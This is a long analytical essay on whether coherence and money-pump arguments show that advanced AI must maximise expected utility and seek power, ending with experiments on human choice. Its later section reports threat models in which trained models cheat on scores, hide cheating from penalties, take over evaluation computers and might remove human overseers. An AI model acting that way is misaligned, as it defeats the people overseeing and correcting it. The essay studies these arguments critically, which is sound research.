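A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Suppose someone believes that a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. Yudkowsky offers him 0.8 apples if it lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails, in exchange for one apple. The person values the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so he accepts and loses 0.2 apples whichever way the coin lands.

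The same method gives the rule for conditional probability. Suppose a bookmaker will buy or sell three tickets at fixed prices. The first costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it rains. The second costs 70 cents and pays $1 if it rains and a match is cancelled, with a refund if it stays dry. The third also pays $1 if it rains and the match is cancelled, but has no refund. It costs 20 cents, though the other two prices imply 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 cents. An opponent who sells the bookmaker ten of each of the first two tickets and buys ten of the third makes $4 if it stays dry and $1 if it rains.

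### What the theorems prove

These examples show that particular violations can leave an agent worse off. Establishing premise 1 requires showing that every agent without a utility function is exploitable. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley reviewed the theorems that writers on AI had cited for this claim and concluded that none of them proves it.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem links a utility function to the four axioms but does not involve trades or losses. It therefore supports premise 1 only if a separate argument shows that violating any one of the axioms makes an agent exploitable. Even *AI prediction case study 5*, which criticises Omohundro, makes the common mistake of describing the theorem as a proof that other agents or the environment can exploit any decision process that doesn't maximise expected utility. Savage's theorem has the same limitation. Dutch-book theorems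 do concern sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief, so an agent could meet those constraints and still have circular preferences over the prizes.

According to Thornley, Omohundro's own derivation of a utility function leaves out completeness and continuity, and treats a lack of cycles as if it were transitivity. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but has no preference between A and C, has no cycle in its preferences but still violates transitivity.

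The strongest candidate is the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. It concerns policies, or rules for acting on what one observes. If no alternative to a policy does better in some circumstances and worse in none, that policy maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to the circumstances. Conversely, any policy that maximises expected utility when all those probabilities are positive has no such alternative. Yudkowsky thinks the theorem is the real argument for expected utility, though he could not reduce it to a simple demonstration. In a footnote he grants that his own examples are not coherence theorems but "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist".

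A farmer's choice of crop illustrates the idea.

| Crop | Utility in a wet year | Utility in a dry year |
|---|---|---|
| Rice | 10 | 0 |
| Maize | 7 | 6 |
| Millet | 0 | 9 |
| Beans | 3 | 5 |

Maize does better than beans in both kinds of year, so beans are dominated, and no probability of a wet year would make them the best choice. Of the other crops, rice is best when the probability of a wet year is above 2/3, maize when it is between 0.3 and 2/3, and millet when it is below 0.3. A farmer who merely avoids dominated crops therefore acts as if she assigned a probability to a wet year and maximised expected utility.

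The AI safety researcher John Wentworth gives a geometric version of this result. If we plot each policy as a point, with one axis for each possible world, the undominated policies lie along the outer edge. The slope of a line that touches the edge at the agent's choice gives the relative probabilities that the agent acts on. Wentworth and David Lorell also wrote *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, a post on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place.

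In the farmer's table, every result already has a utility. The complete class theorem likewise assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and it shows only how such an agent must deal with uncertainty. Thornley considers this fatal to the argument, because completeness and transitivity are a large part of what it is supposed to establish.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that an English summary of a theorem never lists every assumption. He also proved a small coherence theorem about an agent that has a price for moving from any possible world to any other. If the agent would pay $3 to move from the first world to the second and $2 to move from the second to the third, it must demand at least $5 to return from the third to the first. Otherwise a trader could profit by moving it around the loop. The proof is valid, but an agent with an exact price for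 every move already has complete preferences. Shah agrees with Thornley that the complete class theorem covers only agents with complete preferences, and they disagree mainly about whether leaving out that condition was a serious mistake. It was a serious mistake in an argument about what any advanced AI must be like, because the condition excludes agents with incomplete preferences.

### Agents with preferential gaps

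An agent without complete preferences has at least one preferential gap, a lack of preference between two options that remains when either is slightly improved. Indifference doesn't remain, since someone indifferent between two pots of $10 will take whichever one gets an extra dollar. In Thornley's example, an agent has to choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If it has no preference, and still has none when a dollar is added to the egg, it has a gap. It can still pick one, but the pick doesn't show that it values the two equally.

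No single utility function fits an agent with incomplete preferences, which means that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one nor values them equally. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) gives the example of someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If having no preference meant equal utility, anchovy would have the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni. Mushroom and pepperoni would then have equal utility, which contradicts the preference for pepperoni.

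Decision theorists had doubted completeness long before this debate. Duarte (2026), in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation*, quotes the economist Robert Aumann calling completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. Duarte represents incomplete preferences by a family of utility functions. The agent finds one option at least as good as another only when every function agrees. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rationality does not require completeness.

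Gustafsson gives a money-pump argument against gaps, based on a suggestion by the philosopher Ruth Chang. Let A be the egg, A− the same egg with a dollar less, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A− and has a gap between B and each of the two eggs. It starts with A and knows that it will receive two offers.

1. The agent may exchange A for B. It has no preference between them, so it may accept.
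2. If it accepted, it may exchange B for A−. It has no preference here either, so it may accept again.

If the agent accepts both offers, it ends up with A−, although it could have kept A. But its preferences allow this result without forcing it, whereas the academic with circular preferences could avoid paying the dean only by acting against a preference.

Thornley's agent avoids the loss with a policy of never choosing an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. When it exchanges A for B in step 1, it turns down A. In step 2 it can keep B or take A−. The policy rules out A−, which the agent likes less than A, but allows B, which it does not like less than A. If it had refused the first offer, it would still have A. It therefore finishes with A or B, never A−.

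Thornley shows that a rule of this kind never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which offers are coming and can reason backwards. Suppose the agent turned down A and now has to choose between P and Q, and it prefers P. The rule could make it act against that preference only by ruling out P and leaving Q. It would rule out P only if the agent liked P less than A. By transitivity, the agent would then like Q less than A too. Both options would be worse than A, and an agent that could see this coming would have kept A.

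The policy does conflict with a principle Gustafsson relies on, which he calls decision-tree separability: only the options still within reach should affect whether a choice is rational. In step 2, Thornley's agent refuses A− because of an egg it can no longer have. Gustafsson defends the principle at length, and whether the agent is irrational to look back matters to him, but a prediction about AI depends only on whether an advanced system would behave this way. A system that did would avoid the sure loss, and would need only a record of what it had turned down. Even if it were irrational by Gustafsson's standard, it would lose nothing as a result, and Omohundro's argument rests entirely on such losses.

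Thornley notes that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms (transitivity, independence and continuity) also assume complete preferences. One of Thornley's readers suggested a money pump for an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C, meaning it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. The agent might choose C over A, then pay a penny to trade up to B and another to trade up to A. But if it knows about those offers in advance, it can see that choosing C would leave it with A minus two cents, so it chooses A at the start.

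Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proved more generally that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid sure losses, even under uncertainty, by following a particular rule for choosing plans. The agent compares whole plans, sets aside any that its preferences rule out, and then picks any remaining plan that was not, at an earlier stage, strictly worse than another remaining one. Petersen calls such an agent invulnerable because its preferences never force it into a sure loss and it never takes one that they merely permit. The result holds for agents that re-plan at every step, agents that predict their own later choices and agents that stick to their original plan, although for the first group the probabilities of events must also not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Petersen assumes only that no cycle of preferences contains a strict preference,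 which is a weaker condition than transitivity.

Premise 1 is false as it stands, because an agent with preferential gaps has no utility function but can still avoid every sure loss.

### Whether the gaps close

Wentworth and Lorell object instead that agents with incomplete preferences miss out on gains they could have had. Wentworth models such an agent as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto over any change. Suppose one subagent cares about a company's profits and the other about its reputation. Two proposals come up in turn. The first is worth +5 to the profit subagent and −1 to the reputation subagent, and the second is worth −1 and +5. If each subagent vetoes the proposal that hurts it, neither passes and both subagents score 0. If they agree in advance to let both proposals through, each gains 4. A committee that makes every such bargain will start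 to look like a single agent maximising a weighted sum of the two utilities.

The example shows that a committee voting on one proposal at a time does badly, but it doesn't show that the gaps disappear. An agent following Petersen's rule would compare all four plans at the start. Refusing both proposals is worse for both subagents than accepting both, so the agent would drop that plan. The remaining plans score (4, 4) for accepting both, (5, −1) for accepting only the first and (−1, 5) for accepting only the second. None of these is better than another for both subagents, so the agent may choose any.

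After the agent has chosen, an observer can always find weights that fit the choice. Equal weights explain (4, 4), and a weight of at least 5/6 on profit explains (5, −1). The observer could not have worked out those weights beforehand, and the agent may choose differently the next time it faces the same proposals. Petersen compares this to a hungry and thirsty mule between a bale of hay and a bucket of water. Once the mule is walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but it was free to go either way when it set out.

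Critics answered that this doesn't remove the problem, since the agent in effect completes its preferences when it adopts a plan. They have a point about any single run, where the choices will look like those of an agent with a utility function. But the argument for premise 1 was meant to support predictions about systems not yet built, and an agent's freedom to choose which plan to adopt limits such predictions.

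Petersen's comparison with the mule assumes that the agent can foresee all the options it might face. For agents that can't and that face no chance events, he proved limits on how far their choices can fill the gaps in their preferences. The choices fill none of the gaps if no new options appear, and if new ones do, the number of options that the agent cannot compare with one another permanently limits how much the choices can fill in.

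Others argue that for any capable agent with gaps in its preferences, one could build an equally capable agent without them, and that the second agent would often be simpler. That may well be true, and it is a reason to think that developers or training processes might arrive at complete preferences. But this reason is unrelated to whether the gaps make an agent exploitable, and its strength depends on how people build and train AI systems.

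### Continuity and the price of being unexploitable

The case for continuity has a separate problem, which the philosopher Adam Bales described in 2023. An agent that violates continuity because it would never risk some catastrophe will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of it, and the same to remove a risk of 1%, 0.01% or any smaller amount. These payments may seem strange, but each one buys a real reduction in risk, so the agent never loses money for nothing. Gustafsson, too, found only an argument that is "almost" a money pump. Bales adds that a machine built to promote well-being might reasonably have such preferences if it thought that infinitely many people could suffer. A swindler who promised it an infinite benefit for £100 would still have to persuade it that this was the best use of the money.

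Continuity may be unnecessary, since mathematicians have formal models of choice without it. Bales's doubts about premise 2 are more damaging. A weakness does no harm if nobody is in a position to exploit it. Fraudsters who lie, employers who use their economic power and investors who know more than the people they trade with can also exploit someone whose preferences satisfy every axiom. Developers might protect an AI better by teaching it about financial markets than by making its preferences consistent.

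Consistency also has drawbacks, including the heavy computation that exact maximisation requires. A system with circular preferences may also have little reason to make them consistent in a successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a consistent successor has to drop or reverse one of those preferences. A successor that prefers A to C will pay to exchange C for A, which the original system regards as paying to make things worse.

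Successful organisations survive with exploitable preferences. On a board of three, Alice and Bob may prefer option X to Y, Bob and Carol Y to Z, and Carol and Alice Z to X, so majority voting produces a cycle even if each member's preferences are consistent. Companies compete fiercely, and many of their boards vote this way, presumably because the cycles rarely do much harm or because voting has other advantages. Bales acknowledges that the comparison with AI is loose, but it counts against the idea that competition removes every weakness. Omohundro already allows for this, because he expects agents to repair their preferences only if the repair doesn't take too many resources.

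Unlike Thornley, Bales suspects that the exploitation argument for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model how an AI behaves. A preference is then a disposition to choose, which leaves less room for gaps in the AI's preferences. He still rejects the overall argument because of continuity and the drawbacks of avoiding exploitation.

### The version that survives

Premise 1 is true of agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. By the complete class theorem, such an agent either acts as if it maximised expected utility or follows a policy that another policy dominates. In Yudkowsky's example, a hospital administrator named Robert has $100 million to spend and wants only to save as many lives as possible. If he pays $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one child and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people, he could save more lives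 by moving the money. Once no such move is left, and setting aside complications with projects too large for his budget, his decisions fit a consistent price per life, even if he would be horrified to name one.

The example works because Yudkowsky gave Robert a goal that ranks every possible budget. Exploitation arguments don't show that an AI must have a goal like that. Shah draws the same conclusion, and thinks anyone arguing for AI risk has to explain separately why the AI would be goal-directed. He believes plausible explanations exist.

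Premise 2 still holds if it is read as a claim about pressure on AI systems. Bales expects developers, competition and AI systems themselves to push AI towards fewer exploitable preferences, mostly in situations that AI often meets and where somebody could gain from its mistakes. This pressure would make circular preferences over everyday trades unlikely in a capable commercial system. It would do much less to remove preferential gaps, which an agent can keep without losing anything. It is also unclear how close the pressure would bring a system to being a utility maximiser. Wentworth wrote in 2024 that he knew of no theorem about approximate coherence, that is, no proof that an agent which is almost impossible to exploit must behave almost as if it had a utility function.

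## What a utility function predicts about behaviour

Even if we know that an agent maximises expected utility, we cannot predict what it will do until we know what its utility depends on. Rohin Shah showed this with a short construction in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Take any agent, and suppose we know which action it would take after every possible history of the world. Now define a utility function over histories and actions:

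U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 if it would not

For any agent, we can define a utility function that gives 1 at each step for the action the agent actually takes and less for any other action. The agent maximises this function whatever it does. The construction works for a robot that only twitches, for an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with "A", and for one that follows a table of random actions. An argument that a machine is dangerous because it maximises some utility function would therefore apply equally to the twitching robot.

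We can construct a utility function that fits any single course of events by ranking what the agent did above everything it didn't do. This doesn't contradict von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Most of the theorem's axioms concern choices between lotteries, and someone who watches a single course of events never sees the agent make such a choice. The only remaining requirement is a consistent ranking, which this construction provides.

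A utility function predicts behaviour once we restrict what utility may depend on. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. If her utility depends only on where she ends up and how much money she has, she has wasted two fares, and we can predict that a rational traveller would have stayed at home. If it may depend on the whole trip, she may have wanted to see Paris. Money-pump arguments require the same restriction, since an agent might value the trades themselves.

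Shah accepts that expected utility theory constrains behaviour more when outcomes are snapshots of the world at a given time. But he sees no reason to assume that an AI's utility function would depend only on snapshots. Such functions leave out some things that matter to people, such as whether somebody kept a promise, which depends on what happened earlier. Even restricting utility functions to snapshots guarantees little about behaviour, since an agent that values all snapshots equally can do anything.

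The warning that a slightly wrong utility function could cause a catastrophe also assumes a particular kind of function. Suppose a function over histories wrongly gives a 1 instead of a 0 to one history in which Shah stubs his toe. The worst result of that error is a stubbed toe. The warning is plausible when the error concerns a broad concept, such as whether people care that their experiences are real. Shah still expects a machine with an explicit utility function to pursue goals in most cases, because an explicitly stored function has to be fairly simple.

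### Whether coherence pushes agents towards goals

Grace replies that Shah's argument is about logical implication, but forecasts are about probability, and coherence may make some behaviour much more likely even if it rules none out. She also points out that whether an agent is coherent depends on the preferences that produce its actions, not on whether an observer can find a utility function that fits those actions.

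In her main example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week for a membership that includes classes the user cannot attend. Some utility function fits these purchases, perhaps one that assigns value to agreeing with salespeople. But if the program's actual goals are for its user to have a good membership and more money, and it weighs the two inconsistently, then both the program and its developers have a reason to fix the inconsistency.

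Grace expects changes towards coherence to be small and to make agents more effective. An agent that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin. A consistent agent also wastes less effort, just as a company with one strategy gets further than one that changes its chief executive and plans every few weeks. Grace does not know how strong the pressure towards coherence is, but she notes that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent.

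The red balls are a weaker example than the gym. An agent that is equally content to trade at ten or at fifteen has a preferential gap, which never has to cause a sure loss. The pressure Grace describes is strongest on agents that waste something they value, as the gym program does.

Shah replied in the comments on Grace's post that he had meant to attack a different inference. He agreed that coherence arguments apply to an agent that cares about fairly simple things, but denied that they can show that a superintelligent agent must care about anything. Grace then suggested distinguishing agents that weakly have goals, meaning that outcomes sometimes affect their decisions, from agents that pursue outcomes consistently and effectively. They agreed that pressure towards coherence could make an agent with weak goals pursue them strongly, and that nobody knows how much pressure there is. It remains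 unclear whether intelligence brings even weak goals with it. Shah doubted that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, cared about anything.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, raised a more basic objection in the same discussion. If we define an agent's preferences by its behaviour, Shah's construction makes every agent a maximiser, and Ngo found no other definition in Grace's essay that was precise enough to use. He compared utility to the health points of a character in a computer game. We could prove theorems about health points, and they might help doctors decide whom to treat first, but they would be useless for designing an artificial liver. Ngo's objection limits Grace's argument to systems in which we can identify something that works like a preference. Her description of the gym program simply assumes that we can.

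### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. Omohundro and Bostrom both argued for it. The means Bostrom lists are survival, keeping one's present goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources. A machine that calculates digits of pi and a machine that makes paperclips could both use more computers, and neither can do its work if someone switches it off.

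Bostrom's definition moves from the claim that these means would help agents achieve a wide range of goals to the conclusion that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow rejects this inference in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. To predict that an agent will pursue something, we need to know what the agent would have to give up, how likely the attempt is to fail and what else the agent could do.

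*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021), which Shah co-authored, is the best-known attempt to prove a version of the claim. It models the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time. Because the rewards belong to states, the paper does not cover Shah's function for the twitching robot.

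They define the power of a state as the average reward per step that an agent could go on to collect from it, averaged again over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the total reward from s onwards under an optimal policy, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer affect. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of a reward for each step the agent has to wait. Suppose a robot in a hallway can either shut down for good or go through a door and then settle in a library or a workshop. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutting down has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. Going through the door has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

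These figures depend on how we draw the rewards, and Turner and colleagues wanted a result independent of that choice. They take any reward function, consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states, and count how many reassignments make each action optimal. If the robot maximises only its long-run average reward, the rewards for the hallway and the doorway make no difference. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the three places where it can stay in six ways.

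| Shut down | Library | Workshop | Best place to end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Library |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Library |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Workshop |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Workshop |

Going through the door is optimal in four of the six cases. If there were a hundred rooms beyond it and no two rewards were the same, shutting down would be best in only one case out of 101.

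Turner and colleagues proved that, for an agent maximising its long-run average reward, at least half of the ways of reassigning rewards among states favour avoiding any given state it cannot leave, if it could settle elsewhere. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli raised the proportion to three-quarters for one small example. They added that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

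Turner and colleagues conjecture from these results that optimal agents which care about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they do not prove it. Their theorems cover only optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real systems rarely learn optimal policies, and that some reassignments may be more likely in practice than others.

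### What the counting leaves out

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that a forecast of catastrophe requires many agents to pursue power so far that they permanently disempower humanity, which is a much stronger claim than that agents would want some power. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they value other things too. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state that seeks power will not necessarily destroy all its competitors, since it may give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

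Thorstad also shows how easily the count can change. Suppose we replace the robot's off switch with a sealed dormitory of ten rooms. The robot can move freely among them and do something harmless in each, such as count sheep, but it can never leave. Ten of the twelve places where it can settle are now in the dormitory, so the best place is there in ten out of every twelve reassignments. The reasoning that predicted the robot would avoid being switched off now implies that it will lock itself in. Thorstad calls this the Dreamland problem.

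A defender of the theorem could say that a sophisticated robot would see that the ten rooms are much the same and value them about equally, but that is a claim about the robot's goals, which counting was meant to avoid. The defender could instead accept the prediction, but then developers would have an easy way to keep the robot harmless. The objection succeeds against using counting to forecast behaviour, because the result depends on how finely the modeller divides the world into states.

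Another objection is that designers don't choose reward functions at random. A person who meets an old lady could help, insult, mug or murder her, and most reassignments of moral value would favour one of the three harmful acts, but a moderately decent person still probably won't harm her. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to choose a good reward function, but reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but it is a claim about engineering that the theorem does not support.

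Thorstad makes a related criticism of an earlier theorem that Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published in 2015. Their model divides the universe into regions and gives the agent a utility for the state of each. If the agent doesn't care about a region, it will take that region's resources whenever it can use them better elsewhere. Thorstad finds this true but unsurprising. He gives the example that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. In the model's main example, each region has a weight that shows how much the agent cares about it. If designers gave a high weight to the region where people live, the theorem would predict that the agent moves resources towards them.

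### If goals were random

Gallow grants Bostrom two disputed assumptions: that a superintelligent agent would have desires, and that without careful design we should treat them as a random sample from all possible desires. He imagines an agent called Sia and uses a random number to represent how much she wants each complete way the world could turn out. The numbers are independent, have the same average, and are equally likely to fall above or below it by any given amount.

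Under these assumptions, Sia is as likely to prefer act A to act B as to prefer B to A. Each set of desires that favours A can be paired with an equally probable set that favours B. This holds for a choice between gaining resources and doing without them, as long as no later decisions follow.

With three or more options, Gallow finds a bias. The expected utility of an act with one certain outcome is a single random number, while that of an act with two equally likely outcomes is the average of two random numbers, which is less often extreme. Acts that leave less to chance are therefore more likely to rank first, and also more likely to rank last. This result requires the random numbers to follow a normal distribution, and the effect can be modest. In one of Gallow's examples, three acts that differ in this way have a 38%, 33% and 29% chance of being chosen.

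When one decision leads to another, he finds two further biases, towards keeping one's present desires and towards having more choices later. He finds none towards survival, better cognition, technology or resources. Sia may even leave more to chance by improving her own mind, because she can't know what she would choose afterwards. The bias towards keeping one's desires is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

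Tarsney (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He defines an agent's power by the set of lotteries over final outcomes that it could bring about, and assumes less than Gallow about how random goals arise. If one option offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the option expands the set in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept some risk to get it.

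Tarsney counts survival as a form of power, while Gallow finds no bias towards it. They differ largely because Tarsney makes the simplifying assumption that a surviving agent could produce the same results as a dead one by doing nothing, so that survival only adds options. Gallow allows Sia to care about the difference between being dead and being alive but idle, and her random desires may then favour either. As with the trip to Paris, the prediction depends on which differences between outcomes are allowed to affect utility.

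Tarsney also proves a limit on his own approach. Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and no measure of power can both rank every pair of options and predict what agents with unknown goals will do. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes. It can either rule out one, leaving the other three equally likely, or raise the probability of one to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

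| Agent | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of raising one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome worth 0, three worth 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. No measure of power that ranks one option above the other can predict both choices.

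Nearly absolute power is an exception. An agent that could almost certainly bring about nearly any outcome would do well whatever its goals, so most expected utility maximisers would find such power tempting unless they already expected to do very well or seeking it would require giving up too much. Tarsney thinks his results predict relatively little in a world of many strong competitors, where none can hope for that much power.

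He leaves open whether real AI systems would have anything like random goals. He also hasn't shown that more power for one agent means less for others. For example, if several friends are ordering a pizza and each would defer to anyone who asked for different toppings, they all have absolute power over the pizza. Gallow's and Tarsney's theorems concern agents whose goals we know almost nothing about. But developers train AI systems for particular tasks, so a forecast about those systems has to consider what the training rewards.

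### Risk arguments based on training

Paul Christiano, who helped invent training AI on human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, made an argument of this kind at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems pursuing goals would control what happens on Earth and people could not stop them.

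His argument starts with developers scoring a model's attempts at a task. According to MeteoWeb's *Il rischio di un controllo da parte dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026), he said that they keep the models that learn to maximise the score. Sometimes cheating is the easiest way to get a high score. If developers penalise the cheating they detect, a model may learn to cheat more carefully. The people who enforce the rules are then an obstacle to a high score, and a capable enough model might try to remove them.

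No step of this argument uses the four axioms. A model could have circular preferences about most things and still cheat whenever it gains from cheating. Christiano doesn't need to assume that goals are random either, because he has an account of which goals training is likely to produce. The weakest step is the inference from cheating on tests to seizing power. Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, summarises Christiano's comparison between a takeover attempt and an incident in which AI agents took over the computers running their evaluation. The incident followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, but the agents did not see humans as obstacles or aim for complete control. Whether more capable models would go that far is an empirical question.

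Christiano said that he has no quantitative model of the risk. He put the chance of a takeover at about even if companies developed AI as fast and as easily as they could, and hoped that the real figure would be much lower. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years at 15%. These numbers express his judgement, and the argument must not depend on them.

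Cohen (2026), in *The loss of control of AI*, keeps more of the rational-agent model. Developers train reinforcement learning agents to maximise long-term reward, so these agents have an incentive to take complete control of their reward if they can, which would mean blocking human control. Cohen discusses remedies, including training systems to imitate people or to consider only the near future, but thinks they unavoidably make a system less capable. His argument holds only if the trained agent adopts reward as its own goal, which often doesn't happen.

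A simpler argument relies on demand. Tarsney expects developers to choose to build increasingly agentic systems, because a system that carries out complex plans on its own can replace human labour.

Refuting the utility model would therefore defeat only one kind of argument for AI risk, in which capability alone is enough to make a machine of any design a coherent maximiser that seeks power. It would also remove an assumption behind the theorems of Turner, Gallow and Tarsney. Christiano's argument and the argument from demand would remain. A refutation would not show that incoherent machines are safe, since an agent with gaps or cycles in its preferences can still work hard to get more resources. The twitching robot fits the model perfectly, so confirming the model would not establish the danger either.

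## Laboratory experiments on human choice

A single choice cannot violate the four axioms. Someone who takes a sure $10 over an even chance of $30 may dislike risk, which a utility function can describe. Experimenters therefore look for combinations of choices that no utility function fits, usually by offering students lotteries over modest or imaginary sums. Some experiments also test unstated assumptions behind the axioms, such as that rewording an option does not change how much a person wants it.

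### Independence

The economist Maurice Allais devised the classic test of independence in 1953. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published results from several versions of it. Their participants, mostly Israeli students and academics, answered questions about imaginary sums in Israeli pounds. A typical family then took home about 3,000 pounds a month.

| Problem | Safer option | Riskier option | Chose the safer |
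|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,400 for certain | 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400, 1% chance of nothing | 82% |
| 2 | 34% chance of 2,400 | 33% chance of 2,500 | 17% |
| 3 | 3,000 for certain | 80% chance of 4,000 | 80% |
| 4 | 25% chance of 3,000 | 20% chance of 4,000 | 35% |

Problems 1 and 2 had 72 respondents, and 61% of them made the majority choice in both. No utility function fits those two choices. Since the zero point of a utility function is arbitrary, we can set u(0) = 0. Taking the sure 2,400 in Problem 1 then means that

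u(2,400) > 0.33u(2,500) + 0.66u(2,400), and so 0.34u(2,400) > 0.33u(2,500)

Taking the riskier option in Problem 2 means that

0.33u(2,500) > 0.34u(2,400)

These inequalities contradict each other whatever the two utilities are. The problems differ only in a 66% chance of 2,400, which Problem 1 adds to both options. Economists call this pattern the common-consequence effect.

Problems 3 and 4, with 95 respondents, show the common-ratio effect. Problem 4 is Problem 3 with every chance of winning divided by four. The majority choice in Problem 3 requires u(3,000) > 0.8u(4,000). The majority choice in Problem 4 requires 0.2u(4,000) > 0.25u(3,000). Multiplying both sides by four gives 0.8u(4,000) > u(3,000), which contradicts the first inequality. Yudkowsky's money pump with the switch exploits this pattern.

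The effect also occurs when neither prize is certain. In another pair of problems, 86% of 66 people preferred a 90% chance of 3,000 to a 45% chance of 6,000, but 73% preferred a 0.1% chance of 6,000 to a 0.2% chance of 3,000.

The participants described above were told the odds. By contrast, in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) tested 156 money managers on bets without stated odds. The payoffs depended on how far the Dow Jones share index rose by the next day's close.

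| | Rise below 30 points | 30 to 35 points | Above 35 points | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | 68% |
| First choice, risky | $25,000 | $0 | $75,000 | 32% |
| Second choice, safe | $0 | $25,000 | $25,000 | 23% |
| Second choice, risky | $0 | $0 | $75,000 | 77% |

Within each choice, both options pay the same if the index rises by less than 30 points. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, the managers should ignore that case, and the two choices are then identical. Yet 53% of them took the safe option in the first choice and the risky one in the second. In a similar test based on a football game, 46% of 98 Stanford students did the same, although one in ten, picked at random, would be paid according to one of their choices.

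### A single probability for each event

If people satisfy Savage's axioms, we can infer from their bets a single probability for each event. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes bets for which this method fails. Someone draws one ball from an urn that holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
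|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C. Preferring A to B implies a belief that red is more likely than black. Preferring D to C implies a belief that black or yellow is more likely than red or yellow, and therefore that black is more likely than red. A different utility function cannot remove the contradiction, because the prize is $100 in every case. People probably choose this way because they know the chance of winning with A (1/3) and D (2/3) but not with B or C.

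Ellsberg put such bets to colleagues informally rather than in a controlled experiment. He concluded that we cannot infer probabilities from these choices even approximately, although the behaviour is deliberate and orderly. Later experimenters confirmed that people often avoid unknown odds, but found exceptions. Tversky and Kahneman cite evidence that people would often rather bet on a subject they know well than on a chance event that they consider equally likely, even though the odds of the chance event are clearer. In a large survey of Americans that Dimmock and colleagues published in 2016, 52% preferred a box of balls with known odds, 38% preferred one with unknown odds and 10% were indifferent.

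### The same options in different words

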